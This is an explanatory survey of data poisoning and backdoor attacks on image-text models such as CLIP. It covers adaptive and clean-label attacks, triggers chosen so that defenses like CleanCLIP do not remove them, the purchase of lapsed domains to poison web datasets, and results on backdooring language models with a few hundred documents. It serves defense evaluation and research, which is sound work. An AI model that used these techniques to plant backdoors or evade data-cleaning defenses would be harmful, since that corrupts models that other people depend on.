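# Adaptive and clean-label attacks on defenses against multimodal data poisoning

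## How image-text models are poisoned and where defenses act

Multimodal data poisoning is an attack on models that learn from images paired with text. The attacker poisons a small number of training pairs, by adding new ones or altering existing ones, so that the trained model makes one particular mistake and otherwise works normally. The crudest poisoned pairs are mismatched pairs, whose captions are visibly wrong for their images. A clean-label pair has a caption that a person would accept as correct, so reading the data will not expose it.

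Researchers have proposed many defenses and first tested most of them against crude attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and still achieves the original goal. The main dispute in the field is how much protection a defense keeps against such an attacker.

### How CLIP learns

Most of the research concerns CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector that represents the content. Training is meant to give similar content nearby vectors.

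Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in the original) the model computes the similarity of every image to every caption, $N \times N$ numbers in all. $N$ of them belong to true pairs and the rest to wrong combinations. The contrastive loss, as Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

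Here $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of the $j$-th image and its caption, scaled to length one, and $\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$ is the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The first sum is based on the share of each image's total similarity score, over all captions in the batch, that goes to its own caption. The second sum does the same for each caption over all the images. The loss is low when every share is close to one.

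The trained model can classify pictures without further training. A user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a banana") and picks the class whose caption embedding is nearest to the picture's. Anyone who can control a picture's embedding can therefore choose its label.

### Why a few planted pairs are enough

Take a batch of three pairs, with $\tau = 0.1$, in a model that has already learned a good deal. Two pairs are honest. For the third, an attacker has pasted a small checkered square onto a photo of a cat and written "a photo of a banana" underneath. The similarities might look like this:

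| Image | "a dog on a beach" | "a truck on a bridge" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| truck | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| cat with square | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the dog, the fraction in the loss is $e^5/(e^5+2e)$, about 0.96, giving a loss of about 0.04. The cat's three similarities are all equal, so its fraction is 1/3 and its loss is 1.10. The columns give the same numbers, so the poisoned pair produces about 94% of the batch's loss. The pull on a matched pair is proportional to one minus its fraction. The update therefore pushes the cat toward the banana caption about nineteen times as hard as it pushes the dog toward its own caption.

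A single pair like this would only teach the model about one odd cat. But other poisoned pairs show the square on a bridge or a bowl of soup, also with banana captions, and the square is all these images have in common. Clean cat photos with cat captions preserve the rest of the cat's representation, but no clean pair contains the square, so none weakens its link to bananas. The easiest way for the model to lower its loss over the whole dataset is to let the square override everything else in the picture.

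In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) pointed out that the loss falls just as well if the text encoder moves the banana caption toward the cat, which doesn't help the attacker. They therefore used many different captions about the target, so that moving one image embedding is simpler than moving every caption.

Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between photographs and copies that carried a trigger, defined as two minus twice the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average distance was 0.4 in a CLIP model trained on clean data and 1.62 in a poisoned model, so the average similarity between a photograph and its triggered copy fell from 0.8 to about 0.2.

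### Targeted poisoning, backdoors and how to score them

The square is a trigger. The model gives any image containing it the attacker's label, and this behavior is called a backdoor. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger and makes the model err on particular inputs or concepts. For example, an attacker can target one photograph by planting several copies of it with captions from the wrong class. Targeted poisoning needs far fewer poisoned pairs than a backdoor. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned web images, three poisoned pairs made the model assign a chosen picture to a chosen class 40% of the time. A backdoor with 50% success took 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the data.

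Attacks are measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A good attack leaves clean accuracy unchanged, since a drop would warn the victim. Bansal and colleagues got an ASR of 99.94% and a clean accuracy of 19.06% with 1,500 patched images among three million pairs. Evaluations of a defense should report two success rates for the same attack, the undefended ASR and the residual ASR after the defense.

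ASR needs careful comparison across papers. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified their chosen image, whereas a backdoor ASR counts the test images on which the attack succeeds within one model. Training details also affect ASR. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of patch at the same 0.01% poisoning rate and reached 100%, double the earlier figure.

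The clean accuracies in this literature are also low, typically 15% to 20% on ImageNet, the standard test set of 1,000 object classes. The original CLIP matched a classic supervised ResNet-50 there. Researchers train on only a few million pairs because each attack takes about 100 GPU-hours even at that size. There is some evidence on whether their results hold for models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

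### Getting poison into web data

All of this assumes that an attacker can tamper with the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how. Most large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain name lapses, whoever buys it can serve any image at the old address, and every later download will contain that image. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, roughly 40,000 images, for about $60 a year. For six months, the team logged requests to domains they had bought, and they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

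This attacker controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. This is only a mild handicap, because the attacker can pick domains whose captions already mention the target. One study simulated the attack on LAION-400M, without touching the public data, and trained a CLIP model on the result. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, flipped the label of the targeted picture 60% of the time. This is the best evidence that small-scale findings carry over to large training sets, though it rests on one training run of an expensive model.

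The team searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this and found none. They proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every image so that anyone downloading a dataset can reject changed files, and the maintainers of six datasets adopted this. However, the hash check also rejects images that a host has merely resized or re-encoded.

Backdoors can arise without any attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. They reconstructed a trigger from a public CLIP model trained on a larger, related dataset, and it worked on 98.92% of the ImageNet photos they attached it to.

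### How many poisons it takes

Early work expressed the number of poisoned pairs an attack needs as a percentage of the dataset. This made large models look safer, because 0.01% of a billion pairs is 100,000 images. But Carlini and Terzis had already found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets from 50,000 to three million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack held up until the dataset reached about a million pairs and then weakened.

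In the largest test on text models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents failed to implant it, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

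The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in software agents, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 161 times. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacked CLIP through the captions. Success against a single chosen image leveled off at 35 poisoned texts in a training set of a million pairs. Backdoors with a trigger in the text needed 50 to 75 pairs on Conceptual Captions, and up to 250 on a noisier dataset. Huang and colleagues found that the plain patch worked on a ResNet-50 image encoder when 0.01% of the data was poisoned, while subtler triggers needed about 0.1%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of encoder,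 several of the subtler triggers stayed weak even at 0.1%.

The worked batch suggests why the poisoned share of the dataset matters so little. Pairs that the model already fits produce small updates, so adding more clean pairs does little to cancel the updates from poisoned ones. This is only a heuristic, and dilution does matter near the threshold, where the effect of Carlini and Terzis's 75 poisons faded. Even so, a filter that removes 90% of the poisons from a huge dataset may leave enough for the attack to work if the attacker planted ten times the minimum.

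### Two attackers whose results do not compare

All these experiments assume a data-only attacker, who can change the training data but not the training process or the finished model. Other assumptions about the attacker vary. Yao and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture and has no guarantee that the poisons will end up in the dataset. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes one who knows the architecture, the data sources and every public defense.

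A training-control attacker trains the poisoned model and releases it for download, or does the training as a paid service. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) studies the paid service, where a customer hires someone to adapt CLIP to a new task and gets back a backdoored classifier with its encoders intact.

A training-control attacker has far more power than a data-only attacker. They can add terms to the loss, use as many poisoned pairs as needed, test the model against the usual repairs and publish only a version that survives them. The number of poisons is therefore hardly a meaningful measure of this attack. The victim of a data-only attack has the data and runs the training, so can filter the data or train differently, while the victim of a training-control attack has only the weights. If a training-control attacker's backdoor survives a repair method, that is weak evidence that planted web images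 could do the same. However, a training-control attacker could produce any model that a data-only attacker can, by training on the same poisoned data, so a repair that stopped every training-control attack would also stop every data-only attack. No experiment tests every attack, so in practice a result should be applied only to the type of attacker it was measured on.

### Four places to defend

A defender can act at four points.

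1. Filtering before training removes suspicious pairs from the dataset. The familiar version drops pairs whose image and text embeddings disagree; Huang and colleagues instead drop pairs that sit in unusually sparse regions of the embedding space, and discarding the worst 10% brought the ASR of most of their attacks below 1%.
2. Robust training accepts the poisoned data but changes how the model learns from it, as in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which gives images new captions that fit them better in fine detail.
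3. Cleaning afterward fine-tunes a possibly poisoned model on trusted data, as CleanCLIP does with 100,000 pairs.
4. Detection at use leaves the model alone and flags inputs that seem to carry a trigger, as in *BDetCLIP* (2024), which checks how an image's similarity scores shift between two contrasting sets of class descriptions.

Someone who downloads a finished model can use only the last two. Cleaning also requires data the defender can trust. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) presents a detector that works without such data, using only the test image and the suspect encoder.

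### Generators and assistants

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP or similar text encoders to interpret prompts, so an attacker can target a generator by poisoning its encoder. Attackers can also distribute poisoned add-ons, which are small files of extra weights that change a generator's style or subject. *Customization under Fire* (2026) describes a training-control attack in which a poisoned add-on's hidden behavior persisted after users merged it with a harmless one, even when the harmless add-on had the larger weight. Users can also teach a generator a new concept from a few pictures, which an attacker can poison. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu et al., 2025) found that such poisons draw learning away from the part of the image that shows the concept.

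Assistants that answer questions about pictures typically join an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5, a common test model, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model through a small network, and fine-tuning trains the combined model to produce the desired text without using a contrastive loss. An attacker can therefore tie a trigger to output text without moving an image toward a caption in a shared embedding space.

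*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, retested the image triggers that had done poorly with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, this time poisoning about 5%. All of them then reached consistently high attack success rates (ASR) on LLaVA-1.5, with uneven damage to ordinary performance. Five percent is a much larger share than CLIP's 0.01%, but fine-tuning sets are small. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also poisons 5% of its 6,000 images, or 300 pairs.

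## What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is usually defined as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. This definition comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which studied adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters at test time so that a model makes a mistake. Attackers also vary their triggers and poisons in many ways that have nothing to do with any defense, and most variations are of this kind. If the defender changes the defense, the evaluation needs a new attack that takes the change into account. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to a test set, which should be used only after all the tuning is done.

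For poisoning, an adaptive attack must also preserve the attacker's original goal, because an attacker can always get past a filter by planting harmless pairs. In practice, this means that the attack keeps a high ASR when there is no defense. It doesn't have to beat the defense. If that were required, no defense could ever pass an adaptive test, because any attack it stopped would not count as adaptive.

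### Where the standard came from

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers whose defender first discarded the most unusual-looking 5% of training points in each class, using one of five detectors. The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the training set and tried to raise the error on ordinary test data rather than plant a backdoor. Some detectors judge a point by its nearest neighbors, so the team placed the poisons in tight clumps to give each one close neighbors. Others measure how far a point lies from the center of its class, which a few poisons can hardly move. For these, the team turned the detector's rule into a constraint and searched for the most damaging points that satisfied it. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on movie reviews. The older attacks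 they tried, which ignored defenses, all failed.

Knowing the defense didn't always help the attacker. On images of the digits 1 and 7, one of the new attacks barely changed the model's error. This agreed with an earlier proof that combining two of the detectors protects that dataset against small amounts of poison.

Backdoors gave defenders something more specific to look for. A neural network that learns a backdoor tends to give triggered images an internal representation unlike that of clean images with the same label. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two filters from 2018, look for this separation and remove the images that cause it. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, played a training-control attacker and trained the separation away. They added a second network, a discriminator $D$, which receives the model's internal representation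 $H(x)$ of an input $x$ and guesses whether the input carries the trigger. The model then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)$ is the ordinary classification loss, $B(x)$ is 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a clean one, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's loss. Because of the minus sign, the model's total loss falls as the discriminator's loss rises, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. After filtering with spectral signatures and retraining, an ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 1.5% and the adaptive one had 97.3%. With activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%.

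These results are limited because the filters inspected the data using the attacker's own model. The poisoned images were ordinary images with a white square in the corner, so a defender who trained a fresh model on them would presumably have seen the usual separation between poisoned and clean data.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, introduced an attack that only changes the training data. They put triggers on two groups of images, gave one group the attacker's label and left the other correctly labeled. Relying on the trigger alone would misclassify the second group, so the model has to learn to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. This moves the representations of poisoned and clean images closer together, but it also weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the team used faint, incomplete triggers in the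 training data and the full trigger at test time. In Adaptive-Blend, one version of the attack, each poisoned image received a random half of the trigger's 16 pieces, which also made the poisoned images less alike.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over three runs. BadNet uses the standard patch as its trigger, and Blend uses a faint picture laid over the whole image. SPECTRE is a later filter that also relies on separation. In each attack, 150 images carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

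| Attack | Undefended | After spectral signatures | After activation clustering | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 58.6 | 87.8 | 5.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 93.1 | 97.5 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons in each of the six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, but only 6.9% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and none of the Adaptive-Patch ones. The filters began to detect the adaptive poisons when there were 1,000 of them instead of 150. The attacked models were small image classifiers, so these results are not direct evidence about CLIP.

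Researchers on adversarial examples found that a test can be called "adaptive" and still be weak. The share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined 13 defenses from leading conferences and fully or partly broke all of them. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense. Others optimized a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search could have failed to find a successful attack. One defense made the model's output jump in response to tiny input changes, which deprived gradient-based attacks of useful gradients but did not remove the model's mistakes.

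The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy worked on all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is a problem for benchmarks, which run the same attacks against every defense.

The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks, which coax a model into harmful answers, and prompt injections, which hide an attacker's instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the defense papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defenses that change only the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated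 search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

The size of that collapse doesn't carry over to poisoning. Someone writing jailbreaks can try thousands of prompts against a finished model, but a data-only attacker has to plant the poison before the victim trains and can only test it beforehand on substitute models. Still, a low attack success rate on fixed attacks proves as little about a poisoning defense as it does about a jailbreak defense.

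### Accidental wins and empty evasions

The 2017 Blend attack predates activation clustering by a year, so it can't have been designed to evade that filter. Its success rate was still 87.8% after filtering, almost unchanged, which shows a real weakness in the filter but doesn't make Blend an adaptive attack. The distinction matters most when a defense appears to work. SPECTRE cut Blend's success rate to 5.7%, but a version modified by an attacker who knew what such filters look for reached 69.0%. An old attack's failure is therefore only weak evidence for a defense, although its success would be strong evidence against it.

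An attack can also evade detection by ceasing to work. Qi and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the number of correctly labeled triggered images in Adaptive-Blend:

| Correctly labeled triggered images | Poisons that SPECTRE removed (%) | Undefended ASR (%) | Residual ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.3 | 89.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 37.1 | 83.9 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 6.9 | 76.5 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 78.2 |
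| 450 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 |

Up to about 200 images, the attacker gives up some undefended success and gets far more of it past the filter. Beyond that point SPECTRE already removes nothing, so further weakening buys no stealth. (In the last two rows the residual ASR is higher than the undefended one, which gives an idea of the noise.)

Evading a defense is worthless if the attack loses nearly all its strength in the process. When Li and colleagues attacked their own TraceGuard filter, one redesigned attack cut its poison recall, the share of poisoned pairs that it removes, to 1%, but the undefended ASR fell from 87.40% to 8.07%. The low recall doesn't show that the filter failed, and a low residual ASR wouldn't show that it worked, because there was hardly any attack left to stop. A different attack in the same tests kept enough strength to raise the residual ASR from 1.55% to 16.49%, so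 it does count as a successful evasion.

No fixed ASR threshold separates the two outcomes. An attacker who needs the trigger to work only occasionally may accept an undefended ASR of 50%. A more useful test is whether the redesign raised the residual ASR, considered alongside the undefended ASR.

### How much the attacker knows

An attacker may know only the type of defense, such as looking for unusual internal representations or fine-tuning the model on clean data. That was enough for Qi and colleagues, whose attack targets an assumption shared by a whole family of filters. Koh and colleagues designed each of their attacks to evade five detectors at once, because a real attacker might not know which one the defender would use.

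An attacker who knows the published algorithm can target its individual steps. Tan and Shokri did this to a defense that deletes the neurons whose average activity differs most between clean and triggered inputs. They ran it on an ordinary backdoored model to find which neurons it would delete, then retrained the model so that those neurons carried the same signal at a tiny fraction of the strength, which also shrank the difference in activity. The defense then deleted useful neurons instead, and accuracy collapsed while the backdoor remained. Their general-purpose discriminator also gave the backdoor some protection against this defense, but less, and it needed 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to beat the two filters.

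The most knowledgeable attackers know a defense's exact settings, such as the removal threshold or the learning rate, and the encoder that computes the embeddings. The encoder matters a great deal for a filter on image-text pairs, because an attacker who has it can compute each pair's score before planting the pair.

Koh and colleagues tested how well attacks work when the attacker wrongly guesses the defender's training settings. They built attacks for one strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, and let the defender use anything from a tenth to ten times that strength. Against the detector that measures distance from the class center, their most robust attack still produced 22% error at the weakest regularization, while their least robust one produced less than 10%. Changing the training algorithm or the loss function made little difference against four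 of the five detectors. It considerably reduced the damage against the fifth, which discards points the trained model fits badly, because that detector depends on the defender's own model, which the attacker had now guessed wrong.

A defense that fails against an attacker who knows only its type has a more serious weakness than one that fails only when the attacker knows every setting, because changing the settings or keeping them private might restore some of the second defense's protection. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless the evaluation also reports what the attacker knew.

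### Three borderline cases

CleanCLIP's fine-tuning relies on a published set of image distortions. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) chose stripes, triangles and printed text as triggers because these were unlikely to overlap with that set. The attack is adaptive because they designed it with knowledge of the algorithm, even though they optimized nothing and needed no access to the model. It also remained strong. A striped patch had an undefended ASR of 99.8% and a residual ASR of 62.3%, against 14.5% for the usual noise patch. But the attack is adaptive only against CleanCLIP and defenses that use similar distortions. Singh and colleagues also tested the striped triggers against PAR, their own cleaning method, and had chosen PAR's main setting by testing it on the striped patch. Against PAR, these triggers are ordinary attacks.

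BadCLIP optimizes its trigger on the model it will poison and is designed to keep the poisoned model's parameters close to the original ones, so that there is little for later fine-tuning to undo. Its objective includes no particular cleaning loss, so the attacker uses knowledge only of the type of defense. If BadCLIP survives a given cleaning method, that is strong evidence that the method is weak, because the attack wasn't optimized against it. An attack optimized against the method's own loss might still succeed even if the method removes BadCLIP.

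The hardest case is the test that Singh and colleagues labeled an adaptive attack on PAR. PAR fine-tunes a suspect model on clean pairs and pushes its embeddings away from their starting point until they have moved a set distance. Suppose someone poisons the cleaned model again and the defender runs PAR a second time. PAR is now looking for a model that handles clean pairs well and lies far from the re-poisoned one. The original backdoored model fits that description, so PAR might simply find its way back to it. Singh and colleagues tried this with a faint overlay of colored stripes on a CLIP model:

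| Stage | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 98.6 | 58.6 |
| After PAR | 0.1 | 53.5 |
| After re-poisoning | 98.0 | 53.7 |
| After PAR again | 0.1 | 48.2 |

PAR didn't become less effective. The test uses knowledge of how PAR works, and the new backdoor was fully effective before the second cleaning, so it nominally meets both conditions. But that knowledge only informed the choice of starting model. The trigger and the planted pairs were the usual ones, and nothing about them made the backdoor harder to remove. The stripes overlay was also an easy trigger to remove, since PAR had already reduced its success rate to 0.1%. The striped patch still had a 42.4% success rate after PAR on a ResNet-50 image encoder, but Singh and colleagues didn't report re-poisoning with it. So the experiment rules out one way for PAR to fail, with one trigger. An attack that included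 PAR's published loss in its own objective would be a much harder test.

Each cleaning also lowered accuracy by about five points, and re-poisoning recovered almost none of the loss. PAR lowers accuracy by about as much on a model that never had a backdoor (59.6% to 54.3%), so the loss comes from the cleaning itself. An attacker who can keep re-poisoning a model may therefore do harm even if every cleaning removes the backdoor, because each cleaning lowers accuracy.

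### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

One objection is that real attackers know less than adaptive tests assume. A person who buys lapsed domains to poison a web dataset doesn't know who will download it, what model they will train or which filter they will run. Nobody could have designed a poison in 2021 to evade a filter from 2026. On this view, a defense that fails only against an all-knowing attacker may work well in practice, and adaptive tests are stricter than any real threat.

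The standard argument for assuming that attackers know the defense comes from cryptography. Nasr and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. They add that a defense gets no credit for the computation needed to break it, even if that takes a day on a GPU cluster. Koh and colleagues make a similar case for poisoning, and point out that the attacker sometimes knows more than the defender, because the attacker picks the target.

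For image-text models, it is also plausible that the attacker knows the defense. Researchers publish defenses in papers, often with code and default settings. TraceGuard computes its scores with a public CLIP encoder, which the attacker can also download. The attacker can poison a copy of a public dataset, run the published defense on it and see which poisoned samples survive. Even a defense published after the poisoning may face an adapted attack, because someone who buys a lapsed domain that the dataset links to can swap in a new image whenever a new defense appears.

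The objection is still partly valid for exact settings. Koh and colleagues' loss-based detector did much better when the attacker guessed the defender's training procedure wrong, and a defender who trains a private encoder for filtering might get a similar benefit. That protection lasts only while the details stay private, and it is hard to measure because outside researchers can't test a defense without knowing what it is.

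## Triggers that a cleaning method's augmentations do not cover

Singh and colleagues designed their triggers (stripes, triangles and printed text) to fall outside the image augmentations that CleanCLIP trains on. How serious this weakness is depends on what those augmentations do during training.

### How CleanCLIP works

CleanCLIP's fine-tuning uses two losses at once. One is the ordinary contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}$. The other never compares an image with a caption. For each image in a batch, the method makes a distorted copy and trains the model to give the two similar embeddings, while keeping the image away from the distorted copies of other images. It treats captions the same way. If $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ are the embeddings of the distorted copies, this loss is

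$$\mathcal{L}_{SS} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

and the total is $\mathcal{L}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{SS}$, with $\lambda=1$ by default. The image distortions come from AutoAugment, a published set of operations such as rotating, shearing and recoloring. The text distortions swap, drop or replace words.

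Bansal and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor links something in an image to something in a caption, so training each encoder on its own should weaken it. This training affects any particular trigger only indirectly, because the trusted pairs don't contain the trigger. The model is trained to give a picture the same embedding before and after a distortion. If the trigger resembles something that the distortions add or scramble, the model also learns to ignore the trigger. Otherwise, the loss does little to change the model's response to it.

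Tests of the method used CLIP models trained from scratch on three million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The table gives the ASR in percent for three triggers: a small patch of random noise, a faint noise pattern over the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the model poisoned with the noise patch.

| Fine-tuning on trusted pairs | Noise patch | Noise overlay | Warping | Clean accuracy |
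|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94 | 99.45 | 99.17 | 19.06 |
| Contrastive loss only | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 18.49 |
| Distortion loss only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 13.05 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 18.10 |

The contrastive loss alone had almost no effect on the backdoors. The distortion loss alone removed them but also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. With both losses, the average distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's original CLIP by fine-tuning it, and CleanCLIP cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% while clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

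The effect of the combined loss depends on when it is used. When it was used to train on the poisoned data from the start, the noise patch still worked 90.72% of the time and the overlay 99.16%, presumably because the poisoned pairs kept reinforcing the link between the trigger and its target.

### Stripes, triangles and printed text

All three of those triggers are old and well known, and two of them are random noise. Singh and colleagues kept the attacks and changed only the trigger pattern. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on 400,000 image-caption pairs, 2,000 of which had a trigger and a caption about bananas. They then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 trusted pairs.

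The stripes are one pixel wide, in random saturated colors, and appear either as a 16×16-pixel patch or as an overlay at 3% opacity. The triangles are low-contrast shapes at 15% opacity, and the text is the word "Watermarked" in red at 50% opacity. The usual noise overlay is at 20% opacity. The table gives the ASR (%) on ImageNet for the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-50, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, undefended | ViT-B/32, after CleanCLIP |
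|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 6.4 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Noise overlay | 99.4 | 19.5 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 15.2 |
| Triangles overlay | 85.7 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Text overlay | 95.6 | 42.4 | 99.8 | 62.9 |

CleanCLIP removed the backdoor tied to the noise overlay far more easily than the one tied to a striped overlay with less than a sixth of the opacity, so the strength of the pattern doesn't explain the difference. The encoder doesn't explain it either, since structured triggers survived cleaning better than noise on both the transformer and the ResNet-50. But which structured trigger was hardest to remove depended on the encoder. On the transformer, CleanCLIP mostly removed the striped-overlay backdoor and barely weakened the triangle one, while on the ResNet-50 the striped overlay was the harder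 of the two. An evaluation that used only one structured trigger could therefore have found CleanCLIP either mostly effective or mostly ineffective.

Singh and colleagues think that noise triggers fail because the distortions "most likely" include random noise, whereas stripes and letters survive intact. Their explanation for noise triggers is doubtful, since AutoAugment's standard operations don't add noise. Those operations do alter fine pixel detail, which may disrupt a noise pattern, but nobody has isolated the cause.

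There is better evidence for the general idea that coverage matters. Bansal and colleagues found that giving the distortion loss more weight, up to $\lambda=8$, steadily lowered the ASR of the noise overlay. Singh and colleagues raised the weight as high as 1,000 against the striped patch, but the ASR stayed roughly constant even as clean accuracy fell. This suggests that the loss was not acting on the stripes, since a higher weight should otherwise have lowered the ASR.

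A higher learning rate did help. With CleanCLIP at a rate of 1e-5, the striped patch had an ASR of 89.1% and the model had a clean accuracy of 55.5%. At 3e-5, ASR fell to 16.8% and clean accuracy to 49.8%. CleanCLIP can therefore remove the striped patch if the defender accepts that cleaning lowers accuracy by nearly eight points. Singh and colleagues chose a rate between the two, which gives the 62.3% ASR in the table and lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. They attribute the improvement at higher rates to the weights moving far from their poisoned values, not to the distortion loss.

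Their broader claim, that CleanCLIP only ever works by damaging the model, goes too far. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, compared CleanCLIP with plain contrastive fine-tuning on the larger ViT-L/14. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a random patch trigger from 99.93% to 58.04%, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 1.38%. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy (69.65% and 68.99%), so the distortion loss was effective against that trigger. It added much less on ViT-B/32, because plain fine-tuning had already cut the ASR from 84.48% to 13.72%, while lowering accuracy by ten points. Abdelraheem and colleagues didn't test structured triggers.

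### Adding the trigger to the list

An obvious fix is to add stripes to the distortions, which Singh and colleagues did on the ResNet-50. This cut the striped overlay's attack success rate from 61.8% to 0.1% with no loss of clean accuracy, but it cut the text overlay's only from 42.4% to 34.6%.

CleanCLIP's loss can therefore remove a structured trigger very well once the defender has guessed the pattern, but the benefit hardly carried over to another pattern. A defender with a fixed list of patterns has to commit to it first, and a data-only attacker then needs to find just one pattern that isn't on it. Each addition to the list improves the defender's test results on known triggers, but those results are little help in predicting how well the defense will remove a new one.

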